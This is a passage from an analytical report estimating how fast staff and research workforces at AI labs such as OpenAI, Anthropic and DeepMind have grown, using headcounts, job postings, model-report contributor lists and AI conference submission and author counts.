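| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2024 to March 2026 | 2,840 (est.) | 7,600 (est.) | 4,760 | 2.2x |

OpenAI's headcount grew 1.4x a year until February 2023 and 2.2x a year from then until March 2026, so its doubling time fell from about two years to about ten and a half months.

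The table has no count for 2018, the ideal starting year for this comparison, but this matters little for OpenAI. If its staff had stayed at the 2016 figure of 52 through the end of 2018, it would have grown 1.6x a year from then until February 2023. A larger staff in 2018 would mean slower growth. So unless OpenAI shrank between 2016 and 2018, it grew at most 1.6x a year before 2023, well below the later 2.2x. The 52 includes people who left during 2016, so the true starting number could have been somewhat lower, but the two rates would match only if OpenAI had 14 staff at the end of 2018.

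The date of the change is much less certain. If OpenAI had been growing 2.2x a year since the end of 2021, it would have had about 150 employees then, which is quite plausible, so its acceleration could easily have started a year before ChatGPT came out. A start at the end of 2020 is harder to believe, because OpenAI would have had about 70 employees at that point, only 18 more than in 2016, even though it had just launched its first commercial product.

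Growth after 2022 may have slowed again, from 2.4x to 2.0x, but that depends heavily on the estimate for the end of 2024. If that estimate were 1,800 people instead of 1,900, the two rates would be 2.3x and 2.1x. A press report that was a few months old could account for a difference of 100 people.

Anthropic has no usable growth rate from before 2022. Its *Form S-1* (2026) names seven co-founders, and growth from 7 people to 85 in two years is 3.5x a year. Measuring from a few months later, when it had perhaps 20 people, would give a very different rate. The later record is clearer. Headcount grew 3.5x in 2023, about 3.1x in 2024 and 2.7x a year after that, while the number of people added rose each time. A startup's growth rate normally falls this way, even without a boom.

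The pooled growth rate rises from 1.4x a year to about 2.5x a year over the whole period after early 2023. Before 2021 the pool includes only OpenAI, so this confirmation is less independent than it may seem. OpenAI is also unusual because it made the product that started the boom, so it would probably have expanded faster after 2022 even if hiring elsewhere had hardly changed.

The DeepMind row covers years before and after 2022 but has no count near 2022, so it cannot be used to compare growth in the two periods. If DeepMind had grown at a constant rate, it would have had about 2,200 people by late 2022. A lower actual count would mean that growth was faster after 2022 than before, though some of the apparent speed-up would come from a reorganization at Google.

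### The Google Brain merger

When Google merged Google Brain into DeepMind in 2023, the merger added all the Brain staff who joined the combined lab to its headcount at once. They were already doing AI research at Google, so the number of researchers in industry didn't change.

DeepMind and Google Brain merged a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so the merger inflates DeepMind's apparent growth only in the "after" period. As an invented example, suppose DeepMind had 1,500 people at the end of 2022 and Brain had 1,000, and that both had always grown 1.2x a year. If they kept growing at that rate, the merged lab would have 3,600 people by the end of 2024. DeepMind's headcount would appear to have grown 1.2x a year before the merger and about 1.55x a year after it, even though neither group's growth rate had changed.

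DeepMind's headcount before 2023 should include Brain's staff, since the two merged that year, but no reliable count of Brain's staff is available. DeepMind alone grew from about 1,000 people in late 2020 to 6,700 in September 2025, or 1.5x a year. If Brain had 500 people in 2020, the combined groups grew 1.4x a year. If it had 1,000, they grew 1.3x a year. The merger could therefore account for about a third of DeepMind's apparent growth rate, and a larger but unknown share of any acceleration.

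Removing Brain's staff from the later figures would be harder, because some have left, others have changed teams, and the merged lab has hired many people who never belonged to either group.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a lab buys a company. According to Tetley, OpenAI bought or agreed to buy several startups in the months before March 2026, including the AI security company Promptfoo and the programming tools company Astral. Their employees add to OpenAI's headcount without adding to the industry's. A few small startups make little difference at a company of 4,500 people, but xAI's merger with X could outweigh every other change in xAI's headcount.

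### New labs in the pool

The combined headcount of several labs can grow at an increasing rate for years even if each lab grows at a constant rate. The combined growth rate is an average of the labs' growth rates, weighted by their headcount at the start of each year. A small, fast-growing lab therefore has little effect at first but raises the average more as its share of the total increases.

The LessWrong analysis uses a constant growth rate for each company, which makes its rates convenient for illustration. The next table starts with its headcounts for September 2025 and works backwards, assuming that OpenAI always grew 2.0x a year, Anthropic 2.4x and DeepMind 1.4x. The numbers for earlier years are therefore hypothetical, and OpenAI's differ noticeably from the real ones. The last column gives the pool's growth over the following year.

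| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepMind | Pool | Pool's growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | 70 | 0 | 700 | 770 | 1.5x |
| End of 2022 | 1,130 | 210 | 2,690 | 4,030 | 1.6x |
| September 2025 | 7,400 | 2,300 | 6,700 | 16,400 | 1.8x |

Pooled headcount growth rises from 1.5x to 1.8x a year even though no individual lab grows faster than before. In 2018 DeepMind makes up about 90% of the pool, so the total grows at nearly DeepMind's pace. By 2025 its share is about 40%, and the two faster-growing labs make up most of the pool. Someone looking only at the total might conclude that AI companies had responded to the boom by hiring faster.

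As a measure of how many people work at frontier labs, the rise in the pool's growth rate is real, and so are its consequences for how much work gets done. It becomes misleading when someone reads it as a change in the companies' behavior or extends it into the future. This mechanism can't raise the pool's growth rate indefinitely, because once the fastest-growing lab makes up nearly the whole pool, the pool grows at that lab's rate. Fast-growing labs also tend to slow down as they get bigger.

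The change in composition when Anthropic arrived explains only a small part of the acceleration in the actual figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's annual headcount growth rose from 1.4x to 2.2x, and growth for the two companies together rose from 1.4x to about 2.5x, so Anthropic's arrival added about 0.3x. The composition effect would be larger in a pool that included DeepMind, because DeepMind is big and has grown slowly.

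Adding a lab to a series late can also cause a large jump. Adding xAI's 900 people to the about 4,800 at OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025 would raise the total by almost a fifth. Counting every lab from its first day avoids this, but the databases lack early counts for xAI and DeepSeek.

Moves between labs change a combined headcount only when someone enters or leaves the group of companies being counted. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so their move doesn't change the combined total for those two companies. A researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic adds one to that total but doesn't change the industry total. Layoffs need no separate correction because a headcount already excludes people who have left, although someone laid off by one lab may soon be counted at another.

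Even OpenAI's increase covers all staff, and sales-related roles had reached 28% of the company's openings when Epoch AI examined its job advertisements. However, only a drastic change in the mix of staff would cancel the acceleration. If researchers were a stable share of OpenAI's staff before 2023, their number grew faster than the earlier period's 1.6x ceiling unless that share fell by more than 60% by March 2026, for example from 60% of employees to 22%.

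## How much of lab staff does research

When the research share of a lab's staff falls, research staff grow more slowly than headcount. The number of research staff is the headcount multiplied by the research share, so the growth factors multiply too:

growth factor of research staff = growth factor of headcount × (research share at end of year / research share at start of year)

Suppose a lab's headcount grows 2.7x in a year, the rate Anthropic has averaged since the end of 2024, while the share of its staff doing research falls from 40% to 30%. Both percentages are invented.

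| | Start of year | End of year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 400 | 810 | 2.0x |
| Other staff | 600 | 1,890 | 3.2x |
| Headcount | 1,000 | 2,700 | 2.7x |

Research staff in this example double in about twelve months, which is still very fast. Someone who used total headcount instead would estimate a doubling time of a little over eight months.

The effect of a falling research share on research staff growth depends on the ratio between the starting and ending shares and on how long the fall takes. A fall from 80% to 60% would have the same effect as a fall from 40% to 30% over the same period. A narrow definition of "researcher" and a broad one can therefore give the same growth rate, provided the definition stays the same and both groups of staff change at the same rate. If the share took two years to drop from 40% to 30%, research staff would grow about 2.3x a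 year.

### What the labs advertise for

The labs' own careers pages give the clearest sign that the share of lab staff doing research is falling. Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026 and grouped them by function. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest group was go-to-market roles (sales, marketing and helping customers adopt a product). Over the previous year, their share of openings had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

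Much of the increase in go-to-market openings was in technical jobs. Roles that help customers put AI to use, such as Forward Deployed Engineer and Solutions Architect, rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. The rise at OpenAI made up more than half of its total go-to-market increase. A count of "engineers" or "technical staff" at a lab would therefore include a fast-growing group of people who install and adapt products for clients.

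The research percentages represent small numbers of job ads. OpenAI's chip program had 21 openings, about 3% of the company's list, so the list must have had roughly 700 roles, about 50 of them in research.

Denain and Hutcheson give no research share for the previous year, but it can be roughly estimated from the growth in go-to-market roles. All other roles fell from 83% to 69% of openings at Anthropic and from 82% to 72% at OpenAI. If research made up the same fraction of these other roles in both years, its share of all openings would have fallen by about a sixth at Anthropic, from about 14%, and by about an eighth at OpenAI, from about 8%. The true fall could be larger, since both companies were also hiring for new products and data centers.

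#### Who counts as research

The 12% and 7% figures probably leave out some people who should count as research staff. OpenAI says its researchers design improvements to models, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, and catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training. A company might advertise several of those jobs as software engineering. Anthropic, for instance, had openings on a team that builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices tasks. That work improves models directly, but the team also manages outside suppliers. Denain and Hutcheson don't explain how they sorted such roles.

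How roles are classified visibly affects the results. In *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay used an AI programming tool to classify openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Go-to-market roles made up about 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, well above Epoch AI's figures. Lindsay's research category covers fundamental research, work on frontier models, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and alignment. It excludes compute and scaling, which Lindsay counts as infrastructure, and AI safety, which is grouped with security. Under this definition, OpenAI had only seven research openings. Lindsay's and Epoch AI's counts also come from different dates, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap.

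DeepMind looks very different from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lindsay classed 36% of its openings as research and only 6% as go-to-market. *What frontier AI labs*, an anonymous count from May 2026, classed 39% of DeepMind's openings as research or safety, and about 30% as research alone. It is a weak source, though its figure of 29% for go-to-market roles at OpenAI is close to Epoch AI's 28%. Because Google handles DeepMind's sales, DeepMind's headcount growth, excluding the Google Brain merger, probably tracks growth in research staff better than headcount growth at Anthropic or OpenAI does.

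### Why openings are a poor guide to existing staff

The 7% of OpenAI's vacancies that are for research roles doesn't measure the share of its staff who do research, because vacancies only reflect planned hiring. A lab where half the staff do research could devote 10% of its hiring to research for a year and still have far more than 10% researchers at the end. At most, the 7% suggests that OpenAI's research share is falling, and only if researchers also make up a smaller share of actual hires than of existing staff.

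Counting job listings could exaggerate sales hiring relative to research hiring, because the number of hires per listing probably differs by type of job. One general listing for research engineers may stay open all year, while sales jobs are more likely to need a separate listing for each city or language. Nearly half of the sales openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the United States.

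A snapshot of job openings can instead overstate research hiring if research jobs take longer to fill. Suppose a lab hires one salesperson and one researcher every month, but the sales job takes two months to fill and the research job takes six. On any given day, the careers page will show two sales openings and six research openings, although the lab hires equal numbers of each.

Lindsay points out that public job listings miss internal moves, people who join when a lab buys their company, and private recruitment. Private recruitment is probably more common for researchers than for salespeople, since labs try to poach well-known researchers from one another. Lindsay gives it as one of three possible reasons why OpenAI advertised only seven research jobs. The others are that its research teams were already full and that the company had moved on from research to building products. Lindsay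 leans towards the last because OpenAI also had 31 openings for product engineers. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from seven advertisements, especially when rivals were constantly trying to poach OpenAI's researchers.

A longer record of advertisements would help with some of this. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, with an update on November 25, 2026. Daily records show when each advertisement appeared and came down, so researchers can use them to count new listings per month and correct for jobs that stay open a long time. They don't show how many people the lab hired from a listing, and an advertisement may disappear because the lab filled the job or gave up on it.

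#### How much the mix of new hires matters

Anthropic's two official headcounts are 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026. The next table shows how fast its research staff would have grown each year under different assumptions about how many of the original 940 people and of the 4,360 additional people did research.

| Researchers among the added staff | Growth if 40% of the original staff did research | Growth if 60% did |
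|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.6x | 1.5x |
| 20% | 2.0x | 1.7x |
| 30% | 2.4x | 2.0x |

The top row uses research's share of Anthropic's openings in March 2026. In that case, a research share of 40% at the end of 2024 would have dropped to 17% by September 2026. Anthropic added more than four times as many people as it started with, so recent hires now largely determine the mix of the whole company. At a lab that grew 20% a year, the same change in hiring would take much longer to show up in the overall mix.

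In the table, research staff grow more slowly when the starting research share is higher, because the same number of new researchers joins a bigger group. So the larger the share of Anthropic's staff that did research in 2024, the more its headcount growth overstates the growth of its research staff.

### Openings at Chinese labs

Sales hiring has reduced research's share of staff much less at some Chinese labs. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. Only one of DeepSeek's 47 postings was for sales. The investment firm High-Flyer backs DeepSeek, so the lab is under less pressure to build a sales force. ByteDance's Seed and Alibaba's Qwen are research teams inside much larger companies, which may do the selling for them, as Google does for DeepMind.

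MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are more like OpenAI and Anthropic in this respect, because they operate as fairly independent businesses and have to find their own customers. Z.ai's go-to-market openings are mostly for selling to companies and government bodies, while those at MiniMax and Moonshot are mostly for marketing. Wu and colleagues do not give a research share for any of the six, and one would be hard to calculate from job titles. DeepSeek, for example, advertised for an "Agent Harness R&D Engineer" to build the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, which could reasonably count as either research or product engineering.

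Chinese labs also asked for much less experience in their technical openings, an average of 1.6 years compared with 5.5 at American labs. The gap is partly due to Wu and colleagues' assumption that campus recruitment required no experience. Among postings that stated a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. Even so, 100 new researchers at a Chinese lab may include far more recent graduates than 100 at an American lab, and the two groups may not contribute the same amount of research labor.

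Campus recruitment also makes it harder to estimate hires from job advertisements. It accounts for nearly 20% of open engineering roles at the Chinese labs, and a single campus posting could cover a whole intake of graduates.

### Names on model reports

Labs often publish a technical report with a new model, and many of these reports list the people who worked on it. These lists are an attractive measure of research staff because they name individuals and go back before 2022. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, has 31 authors. The table compares it with OpenAI's later reports on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's on its Llama models, Google's on Gemini and DeepSeek's on V3.

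| Date | Model | Lab | People credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 31 |
| February 2023 | Llama | Meta | 14 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | about 280 |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta | 68 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Google | more than 900 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | Meta | about 550 |
| October 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | about 420 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | about 200 |
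| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Google | more than 3,000 |

These numbers rise too quickly to represent growth in research staff. Meta's list became about 40 times longer in 17 months, but Meta already had hundreds of AI researchers when it released the first Llama. A small team built that model, whereas Llama 3 was a priority for the whole company. The lists therefore measure how many people a lab assigned to one model, which can increase greatly without any hiring.

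Labs have also become more generous with credit. The GPT-3 paper had a conventional author list, while the GPT-4 report lists contributors under separate headings for training, vision, evaluation and deployment, as well as legal work, communications and finance. One person can appear under several headings, so a count that doesn't remove duplicates would overstate the number of people. OpenAI's contributor lists grew about 2.2x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, while its headcount grew by at most 1.6x a year. Wider credit and a bigger project must explain a good part of the difference.

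Other labs have different rules for whom to credit. Meta's stated rule for its Llama 3 report was to credit anyone who worked on the model for at least a fifth of the project's duration. DeepSeek's list includes data annotators and business staff, and marks people who have since left. That may be why it has about 200 names when a ranking of AI companies put DeepSeek's staff at only 160. Google's list for Gemini 1.0 grew from more than 900 names to more than 1,300 as the company revised the report, although the report still described the same model.

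A list of contributors can also undercount researchers, because it leaves out those who were working on something else, such as the next model or research that has not yet produced a model. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in autumn 2024 with a separate list of contributors, so the GPT-4o list covers only part of the company's research at the time.

Comparing a list with the lab's headcount is more informative than comparing it with an earlier list. The GPT-4 report lists 280 people, equal to about 75% of the 375 people OpenAI employed in February 2023. The GPT-4o report lists 420, equal to only about 27% of OpenAI's staff in October 2024, if headcount grew steadily between the press counts for 2023 and 2026. Neither percentage is a research share, for the reasons above. But crediting people more generously would normally raise the percentage, so the steep fall is consistent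 with OpenAI having hired mostly outside research. Google's list for Gemini 2.5 equals nearly half of DeepMind's estimated 6,700 staff in September 2025, although it includes people from other parts of Google.

### What is known about the size of OpenAI's research group

The best available number for the size of a research group comes from a podcast. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, describes his organization as "a 500-person lab". The phrase comes from the episode description rather than from Chen, so the number is probably rounded, and it may leave out research engineers who report to someone else. The description also mentions 300 internal research projects, which works out to fewer than two people per project. That ratio would make more sense if researchers worked on several projects at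 once or had help from engineers outside the group.

At about the same time, Palazzolo and Muppidi's (2025) guide to OpenAI's management put the company's headcount at more than 3,000. A research group of 500 would then be at most a sixth of the staff. If headcount grew steadily between the press counts, it was about 3,600 in late November 2025, and the research share would be about 14%.

The guide's headcounts may be somewhat out of date. In the July 2026 edition, *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026) lists roughly 4,500 employees, the same number the Financial Times reported in March. Either OpenAI had stopped growing for four months, despite planning to reach 8,000 employees by December, or the guide repeated an old number.

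OpenAI prefers to describe its commitment to research in terms of money and computing power. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that a person familiar with the company's research plans had complained that original research had become difficult there. Chen rejected that account and said long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's "compute and investment".

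Chen's statement could be true even if researchers are a small share of staff, because computing power costs more than people. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.2 billion on personnel. A few hundred researchers running large experiments can use more of a lab's budget than thousands of people in sales and support. We therefore can't calculate the number of researchers from Chen's statement, and a lab could greatly expand its research budget without hiring many more researchers.

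### How fast research staff have grown

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's research staff has grown between 1.5x and 2.4x a year since the end of 2024, compared with 2.7x for total headcount. The low estimate assumes that researchers made up the same share of new staff as of job openings. This is probably too pessimistic, because some research engineers have other titles and some researchers are hired without answering an advertisement. The high estimate assumes that 30% of the people Anthropic added were researchers, which is 2.5 times their share of openings. About 2.0x a year is a reasonable middle estimate, but it depends on the share of staff who were researchers at the start of that period, which Anthropic has not published.

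OpenAI's research staff seem to have grown more slowly than its total headcount. If between 40% and 65% of its employees did research in February 2023, it had between 150 and 245 researchers. Growing to 500 by the end of 2025 would mean an increase of only 1.3x to 1.5x a year, while total headcount grew about 2.2x a year. If the 500 figure leaves out another 500 research engineers, research staff grew 1.7x to 2.0x a year.

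DeepMind probably has the smallest gap between growth in total headcount and growth in research staff. Its headcount grew 1.3x to 1.4x a year between late 2020 and September 2025, after a rough correction for the merger with Google Brain, and its research staff may have grown nearly as fast. But DeepMind has been hiring product managers, designers and engineers for the Gemini app, so its research share may have fallen a little.

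A falling research share also affects the comparison with the years before ChatGPT. OpenAI's headcount grew 1.4x a year before February 2023 and 2.2x a year afterwards, but in both periods some of the hires were for jobs outside research. Perhaps 80% of its 52 employees in 2016, or about 42 people, did research. Given that starting point, whether research staff grew faster after February 2023 depends on how many researchers OpenAI had that month and at the end of 2025.

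If OpenAI had 1,000 research staff by the end of 2025, its research headcount growth sped up even if almost everyone at the company in February 2023 was a researcher. If it had 500, growth sped up only if fewer than about 230 people, or 61% of the staff, were researchers in February 2023. The GPT-4 report, published a month later, credits about 280 people, but that list includes lawyers, finance staff and others who weren't researchers, and it leaves out some who were. The number of researchers could therefore have been above or below 230.

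## Authors and papers at AI conferences

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have counted their papers since long before ChatGPT. These counts are the longest consistent series on the wider research workforce, although they mix company researchers with professors and students. Three of the main conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, all covering machine learning. Authors submit papers, other researchers review them, and the organizers accept roughly a quarter.

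| Year | NeurIPS submitted | NeurIPS accepted | ICML submitted | ICML accepted | ICLR submitted | ICLR accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4,856 | 1,009 | | | 1,013 | 337 |
| 2019 | 6,743 | 1,427 | | | 1,579 | 502 |
| 2020 | 9,467 | 1,899 | | | 2,594 | 687 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 5,513 | 1,184 | 3,014 | 860 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 2,671 | 5,630 | 1,235 | 3,422 | 1,095 |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 3,218 | 6,538 | 1,827 | 4,955 | 1,575 |
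| 2024 | 15,671 | 4,035 | 9,473 | 2,610 | 7,304 | 2,260 |
| 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 11,603 | 3,704 |
| 2026 | | | 24,661 | 6,552 | 19,525 | 5,357 |

The NeurIPS and ICLR figures up to 2024 come from Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics. Later figures come from the NeurIPS (2025) and ICLR (2026) fact sheets. The ICML figures for 2021 to 2025 come from a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming!*, and the figures for the latest year come from ICML (2026).

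The counts of accepted papers seem reliable. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of AI conferences, gives figures for NeurIPS and ICLR that differ from Paper Copilot's by at most about a dozen papers in any year from 2018 to 2024. But Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* wrongly gives 2,944 accepted papers instead of 2,610, apparently because it double-counts the 335 papers chosen for talks or special mention.

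### Growth before and after 2022

| | Growth factor to 2022 | Growth factor from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS submitted | 1.21x (from 2018) | 1.27x (to 2025) |
| NeurIPS accepted | 1.28x (from 2018) | 1.26x (to 2025) |
| ICML submitted | 1.27x (from 2015) | 1.45x (to 2026) |
| ICML accepted | 1.24x (from 2015) | 1.52x (to 2026) |
| ICLR submitted | 1.36x (from 2018) | 1.55x (to 2026) |
| ICLR accepted | 1.34x (from 2018) | 1.49x (to 2026) |

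ICML's earlier rate starts in 2015, when the conference received 1,037 papers and accepted 270, according to the encyclopedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*.

Growth sped up at ICLR and ICML. At NeurIPS, submissions grew slightly faster after 2022, but accepted papers grew slightly more slowly. The speed-up in ICML submissions comes almost entirely from 2026, when they doubled. Up to 2025 they had grown 1.29x a year, barely more than the 1.27x of the earlier period.

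The years just before 2022 were also unusually slow, which matters a lot for the comparison:

| Submissions | NeurIPS | ICLR | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 1.40x | 1.60x | 1.43x |
| 2020 to 2022 | 1.05x | 1.15x | 1.07x |
| 2022 to 2025 | 1.27x | 1.50x | 1.34x |

Submissions to NeurIPS fell in 2021. The pandemic, which closed universities and moved the conferences online, is a likely cause, but the counts can't confirm that. The slump just before the dividing line makes growth appear to speed up after it. At both conferences, growth has been a little slower since 2022 than it was from 2018 to 2020.

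The recovery also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and submissions were already up 45% that year. Splitting ICLR's growth at that deadline instead gives 1.37x a year before and 1.58x a year after. Growth still sped up, but the first year of the speed-up falls in the earlier period.

Growth looks similar over a longer period. *Position* (2025), which argues that the conference system is unsustainable, fitted a constant percentage growth rate to a decade of AI publications, and the fit explained about 98% of the variation. The paper describes growth in 2023 and 2024 as especially steep and attributes this to language models. Language models may be the cause, but growth at a constant percentage rate always looks steepest in the most recent years.

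### Resubmissions and attendance

Submission totals count some papers more than once because authors commonly send a rejected paper to the next conference a few months later. A paper rejected by NeurIPS and ICML and then accepted by ICLR adds three submissions to the combined total. When acceptance rates fall, authors resubmit more papers, so submissions grow faster than the number of distinct papers.

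Resubmissions have probably inflated the recent numbers. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32% in 2022 to 27% in 2026, and the rate at AAAI, a broader AI conference, was 13% for the 2027 meeting. *高分拒，低分录？* (张, 2026) cites a third-party tracker showing that AAAI received 42,024 full submissions and accepted 5,545, leaving more than 36,000 rejected papers that could be resubmitted elsewhere. Authors also withdraw papers more often. They withdrew 5,042 from ICLR in 2026, about a quarter of all submissions, compared with 6% in 2018 (ICLR, 2026).

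Counting accepted papers mostly avoids double counting, because these conferences don't normally take work that has already appeared at another. But the count also depends on how many papers the organizers choose to accept. NeurIPS accepted 21% of submissions in 2018 and 26% in 2022. This increase made accepted papers grow faster in the earlier period, so it could hide a small speed-up afterwards.

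Attendance is a worse measure than author or paper counts. NeurIPS had 8,648 participants in 2018, 22,823 in 2020 (when it was entirely online), 15,390 in 2022, and about 26,400 in 2025. Dividing the period at 2020 gives growth of 1.6x a year before and only 1.03x after, which makes it look as if interest in AI suddenly leveled off. Dividing it at 2022 gives about 1.15x and 1.20x.

Location and venue capacity also affect attendance. ICLR's attendance fell to 3,758 in Kigali in 2023, rose to 11,137 in Singapore in 2025, then fell to 9,954 in 2026 while submissions rose by two thirds. ICML sold out its in-person places for the first time in 2026, so its record attendance of nearly 23,000 may understate demand.

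### From papers to people

A count of papers is useful here only if it tracks the number of people who write them. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, tested this for computer science from 2010 to 2025. They divided each paper equally among its authors, so that each of four co-authors gets a quarter of a paper. Under that rule,

papers = authors × average output per author

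Submissions to ICLR grew 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025, while the number of distinct authors grew 25-fold. Submissions per author therefore fell by about 4.5%, and nearly all the growth in papers came from more people submitting. The number of authors grew about 1.5x a year, doubling around every 21 months. OpenAI's headcount grew more slowly than that before 2023 but has grown much faster since, at 2.2x a year. The ICLR growth rate is an average over all eight years, so it doesn't show whether author growth changed in 2022.

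#### Larger teams

The mean number of authors on a NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). At ICLR, the number of authors per paper rose by 44% between 2017 and 2025, while the number of papers per author rose by 37%. These two changes nearly cancel out, so the number of papers and the number of authors grew at similar rates.

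The number of names on ICLR submissions, counted without removing duplicates, grew about 34-fold, or 1.56x a year. This is faster than the growth in distinct people because the same people appear more often. Growth in team size inflates the count of names, but it creates a false speed-up only if teams grew faster after 2022 than before.

#### Authors on the preprint server

Li and colleagues also counted authors on arXiv, the server where most computer scientists post papers before or instead of formal publication. About 155,600 people posted at least one computer science paper in 2021 and about 308,600 did in 2025, an increase of about 1.19x a year. The study's long-run figures imply about 1.23x a year between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023. So the number of computer science authors grew no faster in recent years than before, and may have grown slightly slower.

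Some of the earlier growth came from people starting to use the server, not from an increase in researchers. Between 2010 and 2023, the share of formally published computer scientists with a preprint there rose by 25 percentage points. As fewer researchers are left to start posting, this source of growth shrinks, which could hide a real speed-up in the number of researchers. Computer science is also broader than AI. In the eight categories closest to AI, the number of authors grew about 1.34x a year between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, but Li and colleagues give no separate rates for these categories before and after 2022.

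Even a careful count of authors differs from a count of people employed in research. More than half of those who posted in 2021 posted nothing in computer science in 2025, and about two thirds of the 2025 authors had arrived since 2021. Many of these arrivals were not new to research, since roughly three quarters of newcomers to the server between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. An annual author total also includes students who publish once and leave, and excludes engineers who work on a model all year without writing a paper.

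### AI writing tools

Little of the growth in computer science papers on the preprint server from 2022 to 2025 could have come from AI tools helping the same people write more. Li and colleagues found that growth in the number of authors accounted for 99% of the increase. When they credited each paper only to its first author, who usually does most of the work, the figure was 91%, leaving at most 9% for higher output per person.

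Average output per author was stable overall, but authors who posted in both 2021 and 2025 raised theirs by 41%, from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year, with credit for each paper divided among its authors. Newcomers averaged only 0.33, which lowered the overall mean. AI tools may explain part of the 41% increase, but so may seniority, because a doctoral student in 2021 who was still publishing in 2025 may well have had students of their own by then.

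The split between authors and output doesn't show what caused either one. A tool that helps someone finish a first paper adds an author, so its effect counts as growth in authors, even though that person might have been doing the same research anyway. AI could therefore have caused part of the growth in authors too.

The biggest jumps at the conferences came at the end of this period or after it. ICML received 12,107 papers in 2025 and 24,661 in 2026. If its pool of authors had grown by half in that year, the average annual rate at ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and output per author had stayed the same, ICML would have received about 18,000 papers in 2026. The other 6,500 or so would have to come from higher output per author, resubmissions or authors who switched from other conferences. The 2026 figures are therefore the weakest evidence that growth in the number of researchers sped up, but they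 account for almost all of ICML's apparent acceleration.

Conferences have begun to respond with new rules. NeurIPS (2026) required authors to write that year's opinion-track papers largely without AI. From 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, and anyone it counts as a new author to one. Submission counts from before and after these rules will not be directly comparable. If ICLR submissions slow down in 2027, the limits may be the reason, so the slowdown would be poor evidence of a fall in the number of active researchers.

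### Industry's share

Most of the people in these totals don't work for companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) examined about 58,700 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 28% had at least one author from industry, and fewer than 3% had only industry authors, so about nine in ten papers with an industry author also had an academic one. A student's paper counts as an industry paper if one of its authors is an intern who lists the company as an employer.

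The share of AI conference papers with an industry author rose in the late 2010s, peaked between 2018 and 2021, and then dropped noticeably. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* by using a language model to classify 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI.

In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) used author affiliations to identify papers that companies and universities wrote together, among 20,549 AAAI and IJCAI papers published from 2010 to 2023. The share of such papers was flat until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then declined. The total number of AAAI papers was also falling by then.

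Coakley and colleagues found that the five conferences together published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies could have lost a good deal of their share and still published more.

If the decline occurred because university authors were multiplying faster than company authors, then the rapid growth of the conferences after 2022 would overstate growth in industry's published work. Estimates of the number of company researchers based on the conference totals would then show an acceleration that had not happened. The decline does not mean that companies hired fewer researchers, because it began just as the labs were expanding quickly.

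#### Counts for individual companies

The number of papers a company publishes is a poor measure of how many researchers it has. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's count, Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in China, had 612 joint papers with universities over the 14 years. Alibaba had 544, the rest of Microsoft 407, Tencent 203, Meta 98, Huawei 80, Google 57 and Baidu 44. Google certainly had more than a tenth as many AI researchers as Microsoft Research Asia, but it had different habits about where to publish and with whom.

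Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies with the most joint papers. Alibaba was not in the top five in the years before 2019 that Yamauchi and Katsurai list, but it ranked first in 2019 and 2021 and second in 2023. Its rise could reflect a larger research staff, closer ties with Chinese universities, or both.

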